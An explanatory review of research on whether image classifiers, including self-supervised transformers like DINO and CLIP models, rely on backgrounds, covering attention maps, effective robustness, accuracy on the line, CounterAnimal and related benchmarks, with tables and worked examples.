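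ReLICv2 lost more accuracy when its masks cut out part of the object than when they let in extra background. After 300 epochs, it reached 75.4% with ordinary masks on a tenth of the views and 75.2% without masks. Accuracy fell to 74.6% when Tomasev and colleagues added a central rectangle as large as the mask itself, and to 72.6% when they cut a rectangle out of the mask instead. A plain box around the object gave 74.5%, so all three cruder masks did worse than no masks.

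The methods of Ryali and colleagues tolerated mask errors better. When the researchers randomly shifted the masks by up to a quarter of the object's width and height, the gain in MoCo-v2's accuracy shrank from 1.6 points to 0.2 with grey backgrounds and from 2.0 to 0.6 with swapped ones. With boxes instead of outlines, swapped backgrounds still raised accuracy by 1.0 point. But these tests measured ordinary accuracy, which can hide the effect on background reliance. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, using accurate masks instead of estimated ones made MoCo-v2 slightly less accurate on unedited photographs, but its background gap was almost five points smaller.

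A network that ignores backgrounds is also less useful for tasks that depend on them. On Places-205, which tests scene recognition, changing backgrounds during training lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points for MoCo-v2, 2.4 to 4.5 for BYOL and 1.5 for SwAV. Photographs with several objects also remained difficult. Zhao and colleagues show cases in which their network focused on an object other than the one labelled.

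### Do attention maps show what the answer depends on?

All these results come from convolutional networks of 2020 to 2022 and are now dated. The best-known self-supervised models since then are the DINO family of vision transformers. DINO trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network, without labels or negative examples. DINOv2 added a training task for individual image patches and a curated collection of 142 million images. The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters, and the largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion. All three methods compare views of the same photograph, so the argument about shared backgrounds applies to them too.

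Their attention maps nevertheless often outline objects. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) describes how the original DINO's attention maps separated objects from their surroundings, although the model was never trained on outlines. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are not better in every way. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) treats the original DINO as the standard they should reach, because researchers first observed this ability in it.

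An attention map shows how much weight the classification token gives to each patch token, but a patch token may no longer describe its own patch. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) notes that DINOv2, unlike DINO, has unusually large tokens in background areas. According to *DINO-QPM* (2026), the network uses these tokens to store information about the whole image. High attention to a patch of sky in a photo of a bird may therefore mean that the network is using information about the bird.

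Adding registers (spare tokens) makes attention maps look cleaner but does not make them more reliable. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* reports that in large models with registers, the description of the whole image comes mainly from the registers. A map of attention to patches leaves out this contribution, and it cannot show whether a register holds information about the object or the background.

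### Larger models have less focused attention

*A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) found that smaller self-supervised transformers locate objects better than larger ones. It measured the share of the classification token's attention to patches in the last layer that fell inside the box around the object. The table gives the smallest and largest model tested in each family. iBOT and MAE are other self-supervised transformers, which learn partly or entirely by filling in hidden patches.

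| Family | Parameters | Share inside the box, Waterbirds | Share inside the box, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 21 million → 86 million | 68.9% → 64.9% | 68.1% → 65.9% |
| DINOv2 | 21 million → 1.1 billion | 82.0% → 60.8% | 74.5% → 67.6% |
| DINOv3 | 21 million → 6.7 billion | 76.7% → 57.7% | 72.3% → 64.9% |
| iBOT | 21 million → 307 million | 69.6% → 55.7% | 67.5% → 58.3% |
| MAE | 86 million → 632 million | 47.4% → 37.7% | 55.1% → 50.3% |

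The decline is not entirely steady. On ImageNet, for example, the best DINOv3 model had 86 million parameters. Models trained on images and captions showed no consistent trend. Small size alone does not keep attention inside the box, because a supervised transformer with the same architecture and training images as the smallest DINO had only 39.4% of its attention there on Waterbirds.

Registers explain part of the decline. In the largest DINOv2 model, attention was most focused on the object in block 32 of 40. From that block to the last, the registers' share of the attention grew from 41% to 55%, and the share of patch attention inside the box fell by 13 points. The two smaller DINOv2 models did not change this way. But registers cannot be the original cause, because the difference between small and large models was greater in versions without them.

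Test results do not show that larger models rely more on the background. Rammohan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's representations of whole Waterbirds images. The largest model had a worst-group accuracy of 92.8% and the smallest 72.7%, although the smallest had much more of its attention on the bird. The largest model also did better on the rarest or hardest combinations in all four of their other tests. An attention map that outlines the object is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles unusual backgrounds.

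From average to worst-group accuracy, the largest model dropped by 5.0 points and the smallest by 16.0. In log-odds, the drops were 1.24 and 1.08, which is no clear difference given that the worst group contains only a few hundred images. The largest model's whole advantage could come from recognizing birds better, so these accuracies do not show that it gives the background less weight.

Rammohan and colleagues used the finding to build a classifier from two DINOv2 models. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a small model selects the two squares that contain most of its attention, one 64 pixels wide and the other 32. The program enlarges each square to full size, the largest DINOv2 model converts it into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier makes the decision. Neither DINOv2 model needs further training. The table compares this method with running the largest model on the whole image. The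 figures are worst-group accuracies, except for MetaShift Animals, which uses worst-class accuracy.

| Test | Whole image | Two chosen areas |
|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, one background per class in training | 77.7% | 79.9% |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per class | 52.4% | 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| MetaShift Animals | 75.9% | 70.8% |

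With a single area per image on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 94.4% when the small model chose the area and 89.9% when the large model did. A crop centred on the hand-drawn box gave 93.8%, so a more accurate location could add little. Taking the large model's attention from an earlier layer also helped in most cases, but the small model was still better in 16 of 25 comparisons.

Removing most of the picture improved the large model's results on three tests, so its answers to whole images probably depended on the background. Part of the improvement may have come from enlarging the object, which the method also does. When Rammohan and colleagues gave the small model enlarged whole images from the first Spawrious test, its average accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.2%. Using chosen areas raised it to 91.0%, so enlargement alone may account for about half of the total gain.

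The method takes about twice the computation of a single pass through the large model, and it assumes that the label refers to the most prominent object. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the small model's attention did not focus on the relevant part of the picture without extra training. On MetaShift Animals, where test and training backgrounds differ, cropping lowered the large model's accuracy on the worst class by five points.

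## What do effective robustness and accuracy on the line say about background use?

Neither effective robustness nor accuracy on the line measures how much a model uses backgrounds. Accuracy on the line is the finding that a model's accuracy on ordinary test images usually predicts its accuracy on images from another source. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on those other images exceeds the prediction. Accuracy on the line can hold even when every model relies heavily on backgrounds, though researchers have often taken it as a sign that spurious cues do little harm in practice. A model can also exceed the prediction for reasons unrelated to backgrounds, so the effective robustness that researchers often take as a sign that CLIP models are more robust than ImageNet classifiers doesn't by itself show that CLIP models use backgrounds less.

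### The plot and the fitted line

Both ideas come from a plot in which each point is a model. The horizontal axis shows its standard accuracy, on images like its training images, and the vertical axis shows its accuracy on shifted images. With plain percentages the points tend to follow a curve, because neither accuracy can exceed 100%. Researchers therefore stretch both axes, either with log-odds or with the probit. The probit of a share p is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On these axes the points often lie close to a straight line,

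probit(y) = w · probit(x) + c,

where x is standard accuracy, y is shifted accuracy, and w and c come from fitting the line to a group of baseline models.

Suppose the fit gives w = 0.9 and c = −0.4. A model with a standard accuracy of 80% has a probit of 0.84, so the fit predicts a shifted probit of 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.4 = 0.36. The share of the bell curve to the left of 0.36 is 64%, which is the predicted shifted accuracy. Effective robustness is the actual shifted accuracy minus this prediction. If the model reaches 70%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

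On the same line, a model with a standard accuracy of 90% has a predicted shifted accuracy of 77%, a loss of about 13 points, compared with 16 for the model at 80%. A more accurate model therefore has positive effective robustness only if it loses less than the line predicts. This largely corrects for the ceiling effect that makes raw background gaps hard to compare. However, effective robustness compares a model with other models, all of which may use backgrounds, rather than with one that ignores them.

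### The evidence of 2020 and 2021

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, which use only unedited images. They fitted their lines, in log-odds, to 78 models trained on ImageNet-1k without special methods for robustness. The line accounted for nearly all the variation between models on ImageNet-V2, the imitation of the ImageNet validation set (r² = 1.00). The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two collections of video frames.

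Better architectures moved models up the line but rarely above it. Training on larger and more varied data was the only change that increased effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs had 1.5. One trained on 300 million photographs was slightly below the line.

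Effective robustness can also rise when a model becomes less accurate. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network trained normally. They lay above the line because their standard accuracy had fallen even further.

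*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models and used probits. The table gives some of the results.

| Standard images → shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → a new collection of similar pictures | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images → later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
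| Camera traps → new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps → new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The fit was loosest for the camera traps, where the background changes most obviously, although the angle and lighting change too. In a further case, detecting tumours in tissue images, there was hardly a line at all. Networks with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new one.

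Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training length and the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, all three moved models only along the line. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy under distribution shift but added no effective robustness. Similarly, training on more photographs hardly changed the background gap in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

CLIP seemed to be the main exception. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that zero-shot CLIP models had far more effective robustness than earlier models. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested public counterparts of CLIP, called OpenCLIP models, that were trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images. With ImageNet as the only standard test, these models averaged 22.6 points of effective robustness.

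All these models are now old, and later work has changed how to read the results more than it has changed the lines.

### The usual shifts mix many changes

That average of 22.6 points covers four test sets, and the advantage varied widely among them. It was 4.7 points on ImageNet-V2 and 6.9 on ObjectNet, but 39.8 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and 38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. The last two account for nearly nine tenths of the total. A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph in colour, texture and line, and often has no background, so success on sketches is poor evidence about background use.

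The other test sets do not isolate the background either, because nobody deliberately changed the backgrounds in ImageNet-V2, and ObjectNet changes more than the background. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the drop in accuracy on shifted test sets to their larger share of confusing images, which it identifies from a model's class probabilities. Some of these images contain a cue for one wrong class, such as a sea that suggests a ship, while others contain weak cues for several classes. Backgrounds probably account for part of this confusion, but accuracy on a whole test set cannot show how much. CounterAnimal, to which Wang and colleagues also fitted lines, comes closer to isolating the background because it sorts photographs by what surrounds the animal.

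### A line can hold while every model uses the background

Even a shift that changed only backgrounds could produce a perfect line. Suppose that every background matches in the standard images and conflicts in the shifted ones. In the earlier additive model, with *a* for the object and *b* for the background, the log-odds are then a + b on the standard images and a − b on the shifted ones. Therefore

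shifted log-odds = standard log-odds − 2b.

If b is the same in every model, all the points lie on a line with slope 1 and every model has zero effective robustness, however large b is. A larger b lowers the line, but blurrier photographs would lower it too.

Better models could even give the background more weight and stay on the line. If b is always a fifth of a, the shifted log-odds are two thirds of the standard log-odds, which is again a straight line. A model with a = 1 then has a standard accuracy of 76.9% and a shifted accuracy of 69.0%, and a model with a = 3 has 97.3% and 91.7%. On the plot, the second model is more accurate and loses less accuracy under the shift, although it gives the background three times as much weight.

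A model with an unusually small b would lie above the line, but so would a model with an ordinary b that recognizes objects better from unusual viewpoints, if the shifted images include such viewpoints.

Li's composites show that ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the composites can be closely related even when backgrounds have large effects. On the new photographs, the probits of the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.873 when Li included every combination of object and background. On the hardest pairing, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 6.6 points, the correlation was 0.928. With only 14 classifiers, the difference between the two figures could be due to chance, but there is no sign that difficult backgrounds weakened the relation. The correlation was lowest, at 0.661, on the pairing with the easiest backgrounds.

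### The baseline depends on the training data

Effective robustness also depends on the choice of standard test. Shi and colleagues used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test to compare ImageNet models with CLIP models that they trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned photographs. When they plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and seemed more robust. The order reversed when they plotted it against accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

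This happens because a model does worse on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts too low an accuracy for it on the shifted images. In the worked example, an ImageNet model with a standard accuracy of 80% reaches the predicted 64% on the shifted images. A web-trained model also reaches 64%, but it has only 75% on ImageNet because it has not learned the patterns in how ImageNet images were photographed and labelled. The line predicts 58% for it, so its effective robustness is about 6 points, although it is no more accurate on the shifted images than the ImageNet model. Typical ImageNet backgrounds may be among the patterns it has not learned, but the calculation would give the same result if they were not.

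Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each kind of training data:

logit(y) = w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + c,

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. On a plot with three axes this is a plane instead of a line. They fitted it to models trained on either collection and on mixtures of the two. The table shows the average effective robustness, in points, over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

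| Models | ImageNet as the only standard test | Both standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| 37 ImageNet models (in the comparison with LAION) | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| 14 CLIP models trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 22.6 | 1.3 |

The OpenCLIP models are a useful check because they were not used in the fit. The plane also predicted accuracy much better than the line, with R² on ImageNet-R rising from 0.216 to 0.982 in the comparison with LAION models. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for both kinds of training data.

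The two kinds of model may still differ in how much they rely on backgrounds. If captioned web images taught a network to rely less on backgrounds, the network might also do better on other web images. Its higher accuracy on the second standard test would then account for the benefit, and effective robustness would still be near zero. The result removes one argument that CLIP is superior, but it doesn't explain why web training raises accuracy on shifted images.

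The method also has practical limits. Shi and colleagues labelled the web test images automatically, by matching captions with ImageNet class names. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out models with private training data. And they warn that the "shifted" images may be familiar to a model trained on much of the web.

### When the line should break

Using backgrounds lowers accuracy on a shifted test set only if enough of its backgrounds are misleading. Two hypothetical models could recognize objects equally well, with a = 1, but give the background different weights.

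| Share of images with a matching background | Model with b = 0.5 | Model with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (standard test) | 80.8% | 86.2% |
| 80% (mild shift) | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| 20% (reversed association) | 66.1% | 57.6% |

Under the mild shift both models lose accuracy, but the one that relies more on the background remains more accurate. It falls behind only when fewer than about two thirds of the backgrounds match. On a benchmark with 80% matching backgrounds, accuracy would rise on both tests together, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the background cue was harmless.

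Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the association between the cue and the label must reverse or become much noisier in the shifted data. Most of the leading benchmarks still showed accuracy on the line when Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked them. They therefore call these benchmarks, which do not test what researchers use them to test, misspecified.

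Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a network learned to use the tube as a cue. If patients at a second hospital also have tubes in, the network would score well there by relying on the same cue. It would still fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

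Even if the association reverses, the line can persist in some collections of models. It was perfect in the additive example with conflicting backgrounds because the models differed in object recognition but all gave the background the same weight. If moving from one model to another raises a by Δa and b by Δb, accuracy on conflicting backgrounds rises whenever Δa exceeds Δb. The relation turns negative only if the differences in standard accuracy between models come mainly from the background. For example, raising b from 0.5 to 1 while a stays at 1.5 lifts accuracy on matching backgrounds from 88.1% to 92.4% but lowers it on conflicting ones from 73.1% to 62.2%.

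The choice of models therefore matters as much as the choice of images. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested a more varied set of models than earlier surveys had and found negative correlations between standard and shifted accuracy in several real-world datasets. They point out that a study that keeps only the models with the best standard accuracy will miss those that do best on shifted data, and so cannot find the trade-off. One such model is Xiao and colleagues' network trained on random backgrounds, which lost some accuracy on unedited photographs.

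A negative relation does not prove that models rely on backgrounds either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data can produce one when the images also contain many features irrelevant to the label. A spurious correlation can also bend the points into a moon shape, according to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023). This could happen if networks learned an easy background cue before they learned the object, because accuracy on unusual combinations of object and background would then lag before catching up.

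### Images on which better models do worse

A single accuracy for a whole test set can hide a negative relation within part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts. They first train hundreds or thousands of models on the same standard data and record which shifted images each one classifies correctly. They then look for S images that minimize

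correlation(standard accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²,

with both accuracies in probits. Each sⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how firmly image j belongs to the selection, and the second term keeps the selection close to the intended size. A program adjusts these numbers step by step, much as it would train a network. The researchers finally measure the correlation with models that had no part in the selection.

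The table shows the largest selection for which they report a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Collection | Shifted images | Models trained | Largest selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 1,800 | 55,000 (77%) |
| VLCS, objects from four photo collections | 2,656 | 4,200 | 800 (30%) |
| Terra Incognita, camera traps | 6,122 | 2,980 | 1,500 (25%) |
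| PACS, photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 3,929 | 2,804 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all shifted images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. For Terra Incognita, the wildlife pictures of Beery and colleagues, it was 0.89 over all shifted images and −0.77 over a selected 1,000. In VLCS, models with low standard accuracy did better on the selected images than on the whole shifted set, while those with high standard accuracy did worse.

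The selected images are not just the most difficult ones, because the correlation was near zero on the images that models misclassified most often. Random selections kept the strong positive relation. For the X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also used some families of architecture to select images and tested those images on others, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The negative relation weakened but did not disappear. None of these checks used new images, so they do not show how often another collection would contain similar cases. Li's hard pairing did pass a test on new images, but Li chose it to lower accuracy, not to reverse the relation.

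OODSelect also does not identify the cue responsible. The shifted Terra Incognita images all come from one location, where the scenery hardly varies, so differences in scenery probably don't separate the selected images from the rest. The examples suggest lighting and visibility instead. The method selected partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, and left out daylight pictures with the bobcat in the centre, which resemble the training images. A network may still rely more on the background when the animal is hardly visible, but testing that would require changing the background behind the same bobcat. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had other AI models describe the selections, and for Terra Incognita got "frost", "motion blur" and "reflections or glare", but did not find the descriptions consistent enough to rely on.

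Zero-shot vision-language models showed no such reversal. The correlation between their accuracy on the standard images and on the selected ones ranged from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for tissue images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either set, so the standard images may have been as unfamiliar to them as the selected ones. Alternatively, the models may have trained on both, since many of the collections are public.

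## Do CLIP models trained on web images rely less on backgrounds than ImageNet classifiers?

CLIP models trained on web images do not consistently rely less on backgrounds than ImageNet classifiers. On CounterAnimal, a 2024 collection of wildlife photographs, most CLIP models lose more accuracy on unusual backgrounds than an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture. But the photographs were chosen based on a CLIP model's errors. When they were chosen based on an ImageNet classifier's errors instead, the ImageNet-trained transformer lost more accuracy than four of the five CLIP models with the same architecture.

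### Wildlife photographs sorted by background

To build CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal, or an animal that was mostly hidden or too small. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, using 14 categories such as grass, snow, sky and road.

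Wang and colleagues then classified the photographs with a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the 400 million captioned web images in LAION-400M. The model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names, each preceded by "A photo of". For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The final collection has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. A model's score is its drop in accuracy from easy to hard, averaged with equal weight for each class.

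For some animals, the selecting model's accuracy dropped sharply between backgrounds. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees, and 68.9% of water snakes in water but 1.2% of those on the ground.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the hard backgrounds were rare in web data. For each class name, they retrieved the 100 best-matching images from LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind, and counted how often each background appeared. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their count. Rarity does not explain every drop in accuracy. The search returned 34 water snakes in water and 29 on the ground, so ground backgrounds are not unusual for water snakes in web images. A water snake out of the water may be hard to tell from other snakes.

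### CLIP and ImageNet models on the same photographs

ImageNet classifiers generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models of similar size. Among ViT-B/16 vision transformers, accuracy fell by 10.0 points for a model trained on ImageNet labels, 16.5 points for a CLIP model trained on OpenAI's private collection, and 20.9 points for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because the ImageNet model was also more accurate on the easy photographs (85.0%, compared with 73.1% for both CLIP models). A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B, a strictly filtered web collection, is a better comparison because it also reached 85.0% on the easy photographs. Its accuracy fell further on the hard ones, to 70.6%, compared with 75.0% for the ImageNet model (drops of 0.86 and 0.63 in log-odds).

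The best CLIP models closed the gap with ImageNet classifiers. The accuracy of a ViT-H/14 trained on five billion filtered images, with a larger input size of 384 pixels, fell from 90.2% to 83.7%. The accuracy of the best ImageNet classifier in the study, the convolutional ConvNeXt-L, fell from 89.1% to 81.5%. These are drops of 0.59 and 0.62 in log-odds, which is not a clear difference.

The result also depends on whether the average gives equal weight to each class or to each photograph. With photographs weighted equally, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 loses 15.4 points and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 20.0. In log-odds, however, the ImageNet model has the larger drop, 0.97 compared with 0.89 for CLIP.

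The drop also depends on the phrases used to name each class. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's standard set of 80 phrases per class, averaging the text network's output over them. The drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the model used in the selection, and from 14.4 to 10.9 for the ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B, close to the ImageNet model's 10.0. The ViT-H/14 dropped only 4.2 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that their selection had overfitted mainly to the single phrase they used, rather than to a particular CLIP model.

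MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, two early chat models built on CLIP-style image networks, lost 8.3 and 10.0 points, but they recognised fewer than half of the easy photographs even with only 20 candidate labels. All of these models are now dated.

### When an ImageNet classifier chooses the photographs

CounterAnimal's hard group consists of backgrounds on which one CLIP model did badly, which puts that model and its close relatives at a disadvantage.

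In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the whole selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The two selections produced the same backgrounds for some animals, such as sky and trees for vultures, but different ones for others. The hard background for ostriches, for example, was water in the first selection and rock in the second.

The table shows the drops for six ViT-B/16 models in both tests, with log-odds differences in brackets. The last column averages the two log-odds differences.

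| Training data | Photographs chosen by a CLIP model | Photographs chosen by an ImageNet model | Average log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 10.0 points (0.63) | 18.4 points (1.05) | 0.84 |
| LAION-400M | 20.9 (0.91) | 20.5 (0.90) | 0.91 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 (0.88) | 16.5 (0.70) | 0.79 |
| OpenAI's collection | 16.5 (0.73) | 17.1 (0.75) | 0.74 |
| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 16.1 (0.82) | 16.2 (0.81) | 0.82 |
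| DFN-2B (filtered) | 14.4 (0.86) | 14.6 (0.83) | 0.84 |

The ImageNet model has the smallest log-odds difference in the first test and the largest in the second. Its average over the two tests is in the middle of the CLIP models' averages. So neither way of training has a clear advantage when each kind of model is used to choose the photographs for one test.

The drop in accuracy changed most for the models used to select the images. ResNet-50 lost 15.4 points on the original CounterAnimal and 27.7 on the version selected with it. The CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 30.2 points on its own selection and 19.7 on ResNet-50's. Being the model used for selection thus added 10 to 12 points to the drop, which is as large as the difference the test first seemed to show between CLIP and ImageNet models.

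However, most of the CLIP models lost about as much accuracy on ResNet-50's selection as on the original, while the ImageNet transformer's drop nearly doubled. CLIP models may share the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers and have others too. Or the backgrounds selected using ResNet-50 may be harder for every kind of model, which would hide the benefit CLIP models get from not being used to select them. Wang and colleagues see the reversal as evidence that models learn different spurious cues from web images than from ImageNet, so a fair test of each kind needs its own photographs.

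### ImageNet photographs with unusual backgrounds

*ImageNet-X* (2022) provides another comparison, which does not select images based on CLIP's errors. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour or background, set the image apart. The typical images were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest probability. Better models nearly always classified them correctly too, so they are not typical for ResNet-50 alone.

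Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, used these annotations to test 83 CLIP models, 32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet models. For each factor, they plotted each model's accuracy on images marked with that factor against its accuracy on all images, as researchers do to measure effective robustness. CLIP models did better than their overall accuracy predicted on six of the ten factors with enough images, including colour, texture and small objects. They did worse than predicted on pose and on partly visible objects. On images with an unusual background, they followed the same trend as the other models.

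Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models trained on OpenAI's collection did somewhat better on unusual backgrounds than those trained on LAION. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend between overall accuracy and accuracy on unusual backgrounds, so adding LAION images helped with unusual backgrounds only by raising accuracy in general.

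All the models, with or without CLIP training, were about as accurate on these images as their overall accuracy would suggest. In an extended study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) suggest that training images already contain many different backgrounds, which encourages models to give context less weight. They did not test this explanation. A simpler one, which the annotations allow, is that an unusual background need not point to a wrong class. For example, a dog on a sofa counts as unusual if the three typical dogs are on lawns, but the sofa may not mislead any model. The study is therefore good evidence that CLIP has no special advantage on the varied backgrounds of ordinary photographs, but weak evidence about backgrounds that point to a wrong class.

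Bersch and colleagues' results on composite images and the background gaps that Hesse and colleagues measured also show that CLIP models still rely on backgrounds.

### How many of the errors come from the background?

The hard photographs may be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* makes this objection to CounterAnimal and gives the example of flamingos, whose poses differ between the easy and the hard photographs. It introduces a method for estimating how many of CLIP's errors come from the background:

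1. The program sorts an image's patches into seven clusters, so that patches with similar representations are together. One cluster might cover the bird and another the water.
2. It blocks the attention that the classification token pays to one cluster and measures how far the image's similarity to the predicted class name falls. It repeats this for every cluster.
3. It divides each cluster's fall by the sum of all the falls, which gives the cluster's importance.
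4. A segmentation program outlines the foreground. If the important regions overlap mainly with the background, the error counts as background-driven.
5. For the other errors, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

In symbols, if s is the original similarity and sₖ the similarity with cluster k blocked, the importance of cluster k is

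wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ).

A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds caused a similar share of these errors in both groups, 6.23% and 7.26%. Confusion between similar classes was far more common, at 60.4%. The researchers conclude that a drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of background reliance.

These percentages must be shares of the errors, not of the photographs, since 60.4% is more than the error rate in either group. As a share of all photographs, background-driven errors rose from 2.0% in the easy group to 3.4% in the hard group, an increase of about two thirds. The percentages are nearly equal despite this increase because the hard group has more errors of every kind. Background-driven errors account for only 1.4 of the hard group's 14.5 additional errors per hundred photographs, or about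 a tenth.

The method probably undercounts the errors that backgrounds cause. Suppose a snake's appearance adds 5.0 to the score for "water snake" and 4.9 to the score for "king snake". Dry ground adds 0.1 to the first and 0.4 to the second, so the model predicts "king snake" by 5.3 to 5.1. If water instead added 0.4 and 0.1, the model would predict "water snake" by 5.4 to 5.0. The background changes the answer, but the animal contributes 92% of the "king snake" score, so the method would attribute the error to confusion between similar species. Many of the 60.4% could be errors of this kind. Testing this would require changing the background behind the same animal.

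Three details in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* add to the uncertainty:

- The segmentation program looks for the labelled class and for "foreground objects" in general. A bucket next to the animal therefore counts as foreground, although it is part of the background in the sense used here.
- GPT-4o received only the two class names, not the photograph, so it could not tell whether this particular animal was hard to distinguish.
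- The supplement describes blocking attention only in the last block of the network, whereas the main paper describes doing so in every layer. Patches have already exchanged information by the last block, so blocking the water patches there may leave information about the water in the bird's patches.

The method does find regions that matter to the model. When the researchers covered ImageNet pictures with noise, starting with the pixels it ranked most important, accuracy fell faster than with any other attribution method they tried. In a study, 41 people preferred its maps in 91.2% of comparisons. Neither check shows whether changing the background would have corrected an error.

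### COVAR

The same researchers built COVAR, a test set that changes backgrounds separately from other properties of a picture. They chose 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. They then made 11 more versions of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures by changing the object's size, viewpoint or position, or by rotating, flipping or cropping the picture, for a total of 396,000.

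OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original pictures. It lost little or nothing on chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but more than 50 points on alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. COVAR has no control like Mixed-Same, in which objects get new but suitable backgrounds, so some of the loss may come from the editing itself. Human raters gave the edits an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, which suggests that visible damage was rare.

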